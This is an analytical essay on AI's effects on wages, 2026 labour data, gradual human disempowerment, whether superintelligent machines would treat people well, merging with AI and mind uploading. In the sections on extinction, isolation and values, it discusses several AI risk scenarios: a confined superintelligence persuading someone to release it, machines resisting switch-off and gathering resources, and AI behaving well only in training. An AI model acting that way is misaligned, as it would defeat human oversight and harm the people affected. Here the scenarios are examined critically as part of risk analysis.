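Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance within a century. He argues that physical limits will eventually stop technology from improving, and that wages will then fall as AI multiplies and land becomes scarcer. This argument is convincing about the distant future but gives no reason to expect a crash by 2045. Wages would crash that soon only if AI labour grew much faster than the factories and infrastructure it works with. Barnett also thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years.

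Smith accepts that AI could take the land and energy people need, and he favours legal limits on data centres to prevent it. He and Barnett mainly disagree about which resource will run short first. People would have to bid against AI for energy if that ran short first, but they would be safe if computer chips did, because people don't need chips to live. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

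### Wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages change as AI takes over more tasks. Workers start with 66 per cent of national income in all four scenarios.

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Slow, as in the past | They rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Complete in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
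| Complete in 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| A large burst, then slow | They collapse, then recover and grow |

If the economy is fully automated in 20 years, it eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, but workers get hardly any of the extra income.

A toy economy shows how wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. Each unit of output requires one unit of work on each of 100 tasks, and a person or a machine can do one unit of work a day. There are 100 people and 1,000 machines. At first the machines can do 90 of the tasks, so all 100 people work on the other ten and the economy makes ten units a day. This leaves 100 machines idle, so labour is the only scarce input, and each worker earns a tenth of a unit a day.

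Engineers then automate eight more tasks. Output rises to 11 units, which takes only 22 people on the two remaining human tasks. The other 78 have to work alongside the machines, each adding a hundredth of a unit a day, as a machine does. They would do the jobs of the 22 for slightly more than that, so everyone's wage falls by 90 per cent while output rises by 10 per cent. With 5,000 machines instead of 1,000, the economy would need all 100 people on the last two tasks, and each would earn half a unit. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

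In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, works out where such a race ends. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which growth requires, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which need not increase for growth to continue. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If people alone did any kind of it, their fixed numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, so leaving it to them would stop making sense however strong their comparative advantage.

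A worker then earns at most the value of the computation that could replace them. Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

human computation / (human computation + machine computation),

which shrinks towards zero as computers multiply. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers, and at least 10^16 for one brain. Eight billion brains come to 8×10^25, so computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold before this limit fell to a half. At one doubling a year, that takes about 16 years. With Kurzweil's current estimate of 10^14 for a brain, it takes about ten.

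Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. A small group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, a competitive economy would already have arranged their work that way, so wages outside must be at least as high.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computation at all, so wages could still fall far below today's level. In the toy economy, too, workers earn a hundredth of a unit after the collapse, the same as before there were any machines. The zone also needs land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise and that people own the land, but most of the people who collect rent are not the ones who struggle to pay it.

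People may also want some things specifically from other people. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector" may stay scarce. Restrepo doubts that the human touch counts for much. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best. Perhaps not, but people still watch grandmasters play chess even though a phone plays better. If customers spent a tenth of their income on work they wanted a human to do, labour's share of income couldn't fall below about a tenth, and wages would rise with the economy. The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that people will control the wealth AI creates and spend it on human pursuits.

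### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars still made most of them redundant. Smith points out that their feed was getting cheaper. Owners gave them up because stables took up valuable city land and horses took a lot of human time to look after. Some horses were still used for sport and leisure, but the forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that there are far fewer horses than before the car. Nothing in economics guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

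The comparison with horses fails because people can own property and influence the law. They own the machines that would replace them, at least collectively, and can tax what the machines produce. If the economy grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, it would be ten times as large after 14 years. The total wages people earned at the start would then equal less than 7 per cent of output, so a tax of that size could replace all the lost wages.

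Most people own little capital, however, and would depend on someone collecting that tax. Smith thinks almost any government would step in before its people starved. But he also mentions the Indian famines of the late nineteenth century, which killed millions while farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers. India's colonial rulers didn't answer to Indian voters, and the example suggests that the vote protects people more than the market does. The comparison with horses is more worrying if people lose political power along with their jobs.

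### Gradual disempowerment

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half the workforce stopped working today, whereas in a world with human-level AI "we would not be missed". He is thinking mainly about meaning and purpose, but workers the economy doesn't need would also have little bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could gradually lose control of its future, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Firms and governments serve people partly because neither can function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could weaken this dependence in stages.

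1. Firms replace workers with cheaper AI, because any firm that refuses loses business to its competitors. Workers lose income, and strikes lose their force.
2. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They have more reason to please the companies and less reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed.
3. AI takes over the work of officials, police and soldiers. In the past, soldiers who refused to fire on a crowd could bring down a regime, but machines might not refuse.
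4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. The companies can spend their new wealth on influencing the law, AI produces much of the news and advice that shapes public opinion, and people who object have less money and less leverage.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, since everyone involved may only be responding to competition. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an existential catastrophe, even though people might survive it in comfort.

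Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that governments only look after people whose work they need. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments often treat them generously because they vote. But they also have younger relatives who expect to grow old, and pensioners' votes count only because officials and soldiers respect election results. If a few people controlled machines that did those jobs, voting would protect pensioners less.

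Oil-rich states offer some evidence on the second stage, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Several are harsh autocracies, but Norway is not, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Norway still needs its people to run everything else, though, so it can't show what would happen at the third stage.

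*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume that AI keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment would probably provoke strikes, new laws and attacks on data centres. Smith notes that the US senator Bernie Sanders is already calling for a hard cap on data centres, even though unemployment is still low. A backlash could well stop the process, but it would have to come while people still had leverage, and governments might hold back for fear of falling behind other countries.

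Human shareholders might gradually lose control of AI companies, since an owner who often overruled a better-informed AI manager would tend to make less money than one who let it decide. Even if they kept control, that would be little comfort to anyone without shares.

Governments could tax AI companies to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on whoever set the payments. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use the revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions. This protects their bargaining power only while someone really needs the work. People paid by a government to do what AI could do better would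 depend on that government almost as much as if it sent them cheques.

### The labour data of 2026

The US labour market as a whole shows no sign of collapse. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, though employers cut 6,000 jobs over the month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the labour force shrank by a million in a year, which helps explain the low rate. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so a typical hour of work bought slightly less than before. Low unemployment now is a weak test of the wage models, because Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario also begins with rising wages.

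Office work has done worse. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and at RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, estimated in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown report that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, so the shortfall is between 4 and 5 per cent. The researchers say employers never hired these missing workers.

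The size of the shortfall depends on the starting year chosen for the trend line. The actual loss of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, is harder to dismiss. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that finance, information and business services normally add jobs outside recessions. But the decline began only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

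The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing age groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no such gap. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell 12 per cent, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

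AI could plausibly do this, since it is good at the routine work that firms give to beginners. But the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points out that young people also suffer most whenever firms stop hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a finding that in highly exposed occupations, ads for junior and senior jobs began falling together in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

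Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examined the same industries in earlier downturns. By their measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16 per cent relative to older workers and other industries. It fell by about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after the 2008–2009 recession, when generative AI can't have been the cause. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, while this time their employment has held steady or grown slightly. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff, but the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

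Studies that find no effect on jobs are weak evidence too. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen note that American workers used generative AI for only about 4 to 6 per cent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would have fallen by only about 2 per cent, and the two main comparisons that Meng and Chen re-examined are too imprecise to rule out a fall of that size. Hours reported by workers also miss any work that AI agents do unattended.

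Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't would be a better way to test whether AI is the cause, but the first results conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff, and another that links adopting a coding assistant to more hiring of junior programmers. In Denmark, the decline in young workers' jobs was no steeper in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in others.

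## Arguments on whether falling behind threatens humanity's existence

People could lose their wages and political leverage to machines and still be healthy and well fed. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how superior minds would treat the people they had overtaken and, if they treated them well, on how much it would matter that people had lost control over the future.

In the 2010 paper that contains his argument for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He finds fault with the first three and recommends the fourth.

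### Extinction, isolation and inferiority

Chalmers thinks extinction is so obviously bad for humans that he barely discusses it. He concedes that the moral case for enhancing humans is less clear than the selfish one, because someone might prefer to create an objectively better species.

Isolation means that people survive but have little or no contact with the machines. Either group might live in a separate virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere, though those who refuse to merge with machines might be happy with it. A bigger difficulty is that the isolation might fail. In another part of his paper, Chalmers considers confining AI to a simulated world so that engineers can study it safely. The AI must affect people in some way to be useful to them, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could persuade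 someone to release it. Chalmers concludes that if it wanted to get out, it almost certainly would.

Unenhanced humans could live apart from the machines only as long as the machines let them. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live in isolation and attack visitors with bows and arrows. But arrows would not stop a navy, so their isolation depends on an Indian law that forbids outsiders to approach.

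Inferiority means that people and machines share a world in which people are the lesser party. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because the machines would be so much faster. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times as fast as people and make a century of progress in an hour. For such minds, a week of parliamentary debate would last the equivalent of 19,000 years. People could not approve every decision at that speed, but they might still set the rules. Computers already trade shares in millionths of a second, for example, under laws that took years to pass.

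Chalmers also thinks that life as an inferior to machines would lose much of its significance. He would find it more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their equal.

The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers doubts that a mind with a biological core could keep up for long. If he is right, people would eventually have to give up their brains, which raises the question of whether the same person would still exist afterwards.

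### Kurzweil on the people who stay behind

Kurzweil predicts that most people will integrate with AI and that the rest will live pleasantly but be far inferior. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug.

Kurzweil's starkest forecast, in his 1999 book, was that by 2099 people without neural implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues with those who do" have them. Both groups in this forecast still have biological brains, though Kurzweil expected most minds to have moved to software by then. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, a critical review, quotes the forecast and expresses surprise that other reviewers took such predictions seriously.

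The book illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, a woman who has uploaded her mind by 2099. While they talk, she is finishing a symphony that he could not follow because it is too fast and uses frequencies he cannot hear. She says that anyone doing serious work has left their biological brain behind. She says her kind greatly respects unenhanced people, then adds that a law called the "grandfather legislation" requires it. When Kurzweil points out an apparent contradiction in how her society thinks about backup copies of a mind, she tells him he wouldn't understand the explanation.

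She may be right, but an unenhanced person in that position can't tell whether an argument is bad or just too advanced for them to follow, so it is hard for them to know whether to trust the speaker.

Kurzweil reassures readers that the new minds will look like "transcendent servants" to biological humans and will satisfy their needs and desires. He says this will take only a "trivial portion" of the new minds' intellectual power. His figures support that claim. In his 1999 book, he puts total computing power in 2099 at about 10^55 calculations per second, and in 2001 he estimated that ten billion human brains perform 2×10^26. Giving every person a servant a billion times as powerful as their own brain would take less than one part in 10^19 of the 2099 total.

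But people need more than computation, and farming alone takes up almost half of the Earth's habitable land. Machines that had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans, but while they were still confined to the Earth, humans would be their main competitors for land and energy. So machines would have to give up the most to look after people in the early years, before Kurzweil's trillions of spare servants existed.

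### What would keep the servants willing

Someone who can't understand what their servants are doing, replace them or switch them off is not really their master. Kurzweil partly concedes this in his wording, since he wrote that the new minds will "appear to be" servants.

Although helping people would take only a tiny share of their resources, superintelligent machines would still need a reason to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, argued in a 2024 essay that machines would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it is less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He compared them to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who would not give a stranger $77 just because it was a similarly tiny share of his fortune of about $170 billion. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that machines might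 care about people at least slightly, and that slight concern could be enough when helping takes so little. This is plausible, but slight concern might only get people a nature reserve, whereas Kurzweil promised that the machines would satisfy people's desires.

Kurzweil seems to be counting on reverence to protect unenhanced humans. He describes biological humanity as a "revered" legacy, and expects the new minds to grow out of human civilisation and designs copied from the brain. But shared origins alone offer little protection. Humans and chimpanzees have a common ancestor, and many people are fond of chimpanzees, but farmers and loggers have still destroyed much of the animals' forest without needing to hate them.

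The economist Robin Hanson argues that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. For example, a rich, frail old man keeps his house even though many people are strong enough to take it, partly because they want the same law to protect their own houses. Chalmers objects that very powerful machines would have little reason to obey human laws, and that the machines' own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

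History offers examples for both. European settlers had elaborate property laws but mostly didn't apply them to Indigenous people, whose land they took. Humans would start in a better position, since they already own nearly everything and the first powerful machines would operate under human laws. But that advantage would shrink if machines later wrote and enforced the laws, as they do in Molly's society.

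Kurzweil sounded less certain when he spoke to The New York Times in 2024. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* quotes him as saying "we can't anticipate what it is going to do" about something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with a prediction that it will be a good servant.

### Intelligence without good values

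The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard reason for doubting that superior minds would be kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. More intelligence would help a machine whose goal is to make paperclips to make more of them, but would not lead it to adopt a better goal.

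Bostrom also argues that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems, more energy and materials will help it, and it will fail if someone switches it off or changes its goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist interference. People get in its way because they use the same resources and might switch it off. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the machine would neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else.

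Chalmers agrees that indifference alone would be dangerous. If a machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run. If it valued people only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among others, he thinks their chances would still be unclear at best.

Many people think a sufficiently intelligent being would see that harming others is wrong. Chalmers traces disagreement about this to David Hume, who thought reason could serve any values at all, and Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence makes machines more rational in his sense, an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Even Kant's view might not be very reassuring, since a perfectly moral machine could conclude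 from how people treat farm animals that humans should not be in charge of the planet.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and critics of Bostrom's argument rightly point out that it doesn't make bad values likely. Companies train their models on human writing, then reward them for behaviour that people or other models judge to be good. This should make some regard for people much more likely than if an AI's goals were chosen at random. But training rewards whatever looks good to the grader, so an AI could learn to behave well in training for reasons that would not apply later.

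Good values would also have to last. Chalmers worries that a well-meaning machine might need to build a more powerful successor in a crisis and have no time to get the successor's values right. If each generation of machines had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its good values, those values would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations. Fifty generations could pass quickly if minds kept redesigning themselves as Kurzweil expects. But Bostrom's reasoning implies that a machine that cared about people would try hard to make sure its successors did too, and it would presumably be better at this than human engineers.

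### Kurzweil's reply that AI will be part of us

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil accepted that there is no absolute protection against a hostile AI. He thought the best approach was to develop AI step by step in an open market, where people can reject products they dislike. AI would then be so deeply embedded in human bodies and brains that it would reflect human values "because it will be us". In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an account of a recent interview, he repeats that "it won't be us versus AI". He also admits that the plan isn't foolproof, and in a Terasem journal he called it "the best we can do".

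Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, asked, "But which of us?" He expected the answer to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if that first group allowed it. He noted that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that an open market in them would reflect human values. He expected that, without regulation, differences in intelligence between humans would become larger than the difference between people and their pets. The most intelligent would still have their competitive instincts, and would probably respect other people about as much as people now respect pets.

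Kurzweil gave a partial answer in Time in 2014. He wrote that one or two billion people already had AI, so the future would not consist of one group using "the AI" against everyone else. He still expected conflicts between groups, each with its own AI, but noted that rates of violence had fallen enormously over the centuries. This is a fair reply to the fear of a single tyrant. But a person with a smartphone can use an AI without having any say in how a company trains it or when the company withdraws it. And the long decline in violence occurred among people of roughly equal intelligence, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat someone a million times less intelligent.

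The reply that AI is safe because it has become part of "us" can't reassure people who don't merge with it. Without AI in their brains, they are not part of that "us", and they would still face superior minds, though ones that used to be human. Kurzweil seems to recognise at least the economic side of this, since he told TWiT that everybody will need a stipend to take part in the economy.

Hibbard's alternative is to build machines that have no motive to escape human control. Kurzweil had written that no technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round the safeguards of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that this assumes the machine is looking for one. He is right that Kurzweil's argument needs this assumption, but his own approach depends entirely on giving the machine the right motives and being able to tell whether this has worked.

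### Merging as protection

Some people want to merge with AI mainly because they are afraid of it. In *The Merge*, his 2017 blog post, Altman argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will end up in conflict. He would rather have "one team" whose members all care about one another. Otherwise he guessed that humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

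Musk told a conference in 2016 that people would be like house cats even if superintelligence were friendly, and suggested adding a layer of AI to the brain. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more modest case for headsets and other devices that need no surgery. On this view, augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but nobody knows whether it would work.

One advantage of merging as a safety measure is that a human mind already has human motives, so engineers who start from one don't need to work out how to give a machine good values from scratch. Chalmers makes the same point in favour of enhancing or emulating human brains before building other kinds of superintelligence. Human motives include greed and the desire for revenge, but people have long experience of dealing with those.

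However, Altman's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Humans are already one species, yet they have fought over territory throughout their history. Connecting each person to a machine would not connect people to one another or give them the same goals.

Kurzweil's order of events also weakens the case for merging as protection, because he expects AI to surpass people first and then help design the technology for merging. If that AI is trustworthy enough to design a brain implant, people don't need to merge to protect themselves from it, and if it isn't, they shouldn't let it design the implant. Merging could still help if a limited AI, superhuman at neuroscience but not much else, produced the technology before anyone built a more dangerous AI. That would require the dangerous AI to arrive late, or governments to delay it.

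Even if the technology arrives in time, the artificial part of a merged mind would come to dwarf the biological part, which would be under the same pressure to defer as the human owners of AI companies. Kurzweil's 1999 book jokes about this when he asks Molly, who has merged with an AI named George, whether the merger was like a female spider devouring the little male, and she answers that George is the big spider.

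An AI with bad motives would be no safer inside a brain, because it could share a person's body without sharing their interests, as a parasite does. It might even be more dangerous there. ZME Science quotes Kurzweil's description of the finished link between brain and cloud, in which a question goes out, the answer just appears, and "you won't realise it has been done". Kurzweil presents this as an advantage, but people can check or ignore a phone's bad advice because they know where it came from. They would have far less reason to doubt an idea that seemed to be their own.

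Merging also does nothing about AI systems that have not merged with anyone. If the human part of a merged mind contributes little, someone could run the artificial part alone and get nearly the same ability more cheaply. Protection would then require everyone to merge with an AI and nobody to run one separately. Preventing people from running separate AIs would take strict international control, which might be enough to keep people safe without any merging. Requiring everyone to merge would take away the choice to stay unenhanced, and *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports merging, gives as its greatest concern the risk that people will be unable to opt out.

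### Being less intelligent and being powerless

Arguments about inferiority often confuse being less intelligent with being powerless. A person may be less intelligent than those around them and still be able to refuse what they propose, and most people who have lived without power were no less intelligent than the people who ruled them.

| | Can refuse and make it stick | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| As intelligent as those in charge | A voter in a democracy | A married woman in England in 1850, whose husband controlled most of her property |
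| Less knowledgeable or able | A patient who can change doctors | A young child |

Musk's house cat is in the bottom right-hand corner. If unenhanced people could live like the patient instead, being less intelligent would be much easier to bear. A patient keeps some power because they can get a second opinion, refuse treatment and go elsewhere. People would need similar powers over machines, and checking what the machines told them would probably be the hardest part.

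Unenhanced humans could use one AI to check another. If three AI advisers each misled a person 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would do so together only once in a thousand times. But advisers from the same company, or with the same training, might well mislead people in the same way. The benefit depends on the advisers being different, and keeping them different would probably take deliberate policy, since companies copy whatever works.

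Humans could also keep formal power but lose actual control without anyone taking it from them. In the chapter of Kurzweil's 1999 book set in 2029, artificial magistrates are officially the agents of human judges but make most of the decisions, because the cases have become too complicated. Machines also review every significant human decision before they carry it out. Molly mentions both in passing and doesn't seem to mind, though many people who worry about gradual disempowerment would see them as exactly what they fear.

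### Would a comfortable inferiority be a catastrophe?

If superintelligent machines were well disposed, stayed that way and looked after everyone, there is a good case that being left behind would not be a catastrophe. Hardly anyone controls humanity's future now. A voter in a large country has almost no effect on its policies, and most people find meaning in family, friends and work that somebody else could do better. Under such machines, they could keep their family and friends and be free of disease, poverty and war. Iain M. Banks imagined a society like this in his Culture novels, where vastly superior machines run nearly everything and humans have a wonderful time.

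Human self-government is also dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century add up to about 9 per cent for causes other than AI. If kind machines could reduce that to 1 per cent, handing over control might be the best way to protect humanity's potential.

The opposing argument is that a life under someone else's control is a lesser life, however pleasant. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) deliberately assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. As it gets better at making decisions, people who choose their own jobs, partners and politicians get worse results than those who follow its advice, so more and more people follow it. Eventually all of humanity is in something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for a person who cannot. Krook considers this an existential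 threat because no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy.

Krook's main illustration is the "happy slave" of American slave owners' propaganda. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His answer rebuts the claim that slaves were happy, but it can't show that losing autonomy would be terrible for people who really were. The conservatorship comparison also has a weakness, because courts appoint a guardian when someone can't manage their own affairs, and a person who can manage them doesn't lose that ability when someone more intelligent arrives.

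Krook's argument about skills is more convincing. People who have left decisions to machines for generations may no longer know how to run a hospital or a court, so they could no longer leave the arrangement even if no one forbade it. Their dependence would then be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be, and they would have no remedy if the machines stopped acting in their interest.

Chalmers warns that a machine that aimed to fulfil human values might do so by changing them. People who wanted very little would be easier to satisfy, and after a few generations they would sincerely report that they were content. Their contentment would not show that the machines had treated them well, so the failure could go unnoticed. A machine that respected people's choices, including the choice to do without it, would be less likely to change their values than one that aimed only to satisfy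 them.

Being left behind in comfort is therefore a catastrophe only on some views of what people stand to lose. If the point of humanity's future is that people live well, living under superior machines that reliably treat them well might be among the best outcomes available. If the point is that people decide for themselves what to become, permanent powerlessness would destroy most of that future even if nobody suffered, but merely being less intelligent would not.

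The answer also depends on who counts as humanity. Kurzweil includes human minds merged with AI and even the machines that descend from them, so in his view humanity's potential would survive even if everyone who stayed unenhanced died out peacefully. In his imagined conversation with Molly in 2099, she remarks that such people are "not that easy to find anymore". She does not describe this as a loss, though the book's unenhanced readers may see it as one.

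## Thought experiments on surviving a merger with AI

Merging with AI saves people from being left behind only if they survive the merger. If the mind that wakes up afterwards belongs to someone else, the person who agreed to merge is worse off than anyone who refused. Nobody can yet move a human mind out of its brain, so philosophers use imaginary cases to test whether a person would survive.

### Three cases

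In the simplest case, a machine scans a woman's brain while she sleeps and builds a perfect copy of her mind in a computer. The copy has all her memories and believes it is her. She wakes up as usual and may never learn that it exists.

In another version, the scanner destroys her brain while reading it, so only the copy wakes up. The slicing methods used to map fly brains also destroy the brain.

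Finally, suppose surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with tiny devices that each do exactly what the old neuron did. She stays awake and notices nothing, and after some years she has no neurons left.

Intuitively, the sleeper is not her copy, and the woman who changes slowly is still herself. The case in between is harder to judge because it resembles both the first case with a killing added and the third case sped up.

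### Kurzweil's pattern

Kurzweil works through all three cases in his essay "Who am I – What am I". He first considers whether he is the matter in his body, but rejects the idea because that matter changes completely within weeks. Only the pattern lasts, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, so he suggests that he may be that pattern.

Kurzweil imagines that someone copies his pattern overnight and tells him in the morning that his old body is no longer necessary. He writes that he "may beg to differ". He reasons that the copy can't be him, since he might not know it exists. Destroying the original would therefore be the end of him, however well the copy impersonated him. Gradual replacement also ends with a new Ray and no old one, so he concludes that it too "means the end of me". But his body replaces its own matter all the time, so by the same reasoning someone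 who merely resembles him would be constantly taking his place, a puzzle he leaves unsolved.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging with AI, has published an argument that merging would kill him. The weak step is his claim that gradual replacement is "entirely equivalent" to copying a person and destroying the original, which he bases on their having the same result. If a man walks out of a burning house, or dies inside while his twin waits on the pavement, one man is standing outside in both cases, but the man who was in the house survives only in the first.

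Kurzweil also overstates how much of itself the body replaces. Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and keep nearly all the atoms in their DNA. Someone who thinks a person is a particular brain can therefore say that ordinary life preserves enough of that brain, but that replacing every neuron would not.

### Would an upload be conscious?

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be it, and, separately, whether it would be the same person as the original.

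Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living things can have experiences. The philosopher John Searle defended a related view by imagining himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers would be perfect, but he would understand none of them, and he thought the same would be true of a computer following its program. Supporters of this view like to point out that a simulated volcano doesn't erupt, a comparison given by Agar (2011) in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*.

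Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer really does compute. On functionalist theories, consciousness is more like computing, because it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He supports this with the case of gradual replacement. Each device does what its neuron did, so the woman behaves as before and keeps saying that she is conscious. There are three possibilities:

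1. Her consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then there is a single neuron, or an even smaller part, whose replacement switches it off, which is very hard to believe.
2. It fades. At some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing bright colours, so she would be badly wrong about her own experience although her mind was working normally.
3. It stays. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible, and the fully replaced brain is then conscious too.

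People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare effect of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. However, they walk into furniture, whereas the woman's behaviour would be perfect. Agar thinks this would only make the loss harder to detect. He compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease who relies on an electronic assistant for forgotten names. The patient probably knows about the assistant, but the woman might not know that the devices were compensating for a shrinking mind. His comparison shows that fading is possible, as Chalmers admits, but gives little reason to expect it.

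A better objection is that the devices might be impossible. According to the essay *only what is alive can be conscious*, what a brain does probably can't be separated from what it is, since evolution had no reason to divide it into hardware and software as engineers divide a computer. A neuron grows, repairs itself and responds to chemicals around it. Engineers could add these functions to the device, but if it needed them all, it might end up close to a living cell. The argument would then show little about ordinary computers.

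In an exchange of letters with Searle, Kurzweil dismissed the "biology-centric view of consciousness" and predicted that it would be abandoned like other human-centred beliefs. But he agrees that no instrument could establish whether a machine is conscious. He expects people to accept machines as conscious because the machines will show all the right emotional signs, and he calls this a political and psychological prediction. That description seems right, since a machine that perfectly imitated consciousness without having it would convince people just as easily.

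### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. An exact twin would have the same kind of experiences as the original person, but killing the original would still end that person's life.

Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave has his mind copied into a computer without harming his brain. BioDave, who still has the body, seems to be the real Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave, the copy, seems to be a newcomer. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that destructive uploading, which destroys the original brain, kills the person.

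Suppose that engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1 per cent surely doesn't turn him into another person, so he is still Dave at the end. If he can survive this over eight years, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, a few seconds, or all at once. This suggests that a person can survive destructive uploading.

Both arguments can't be right, and the main theories of what a person is give different answers.

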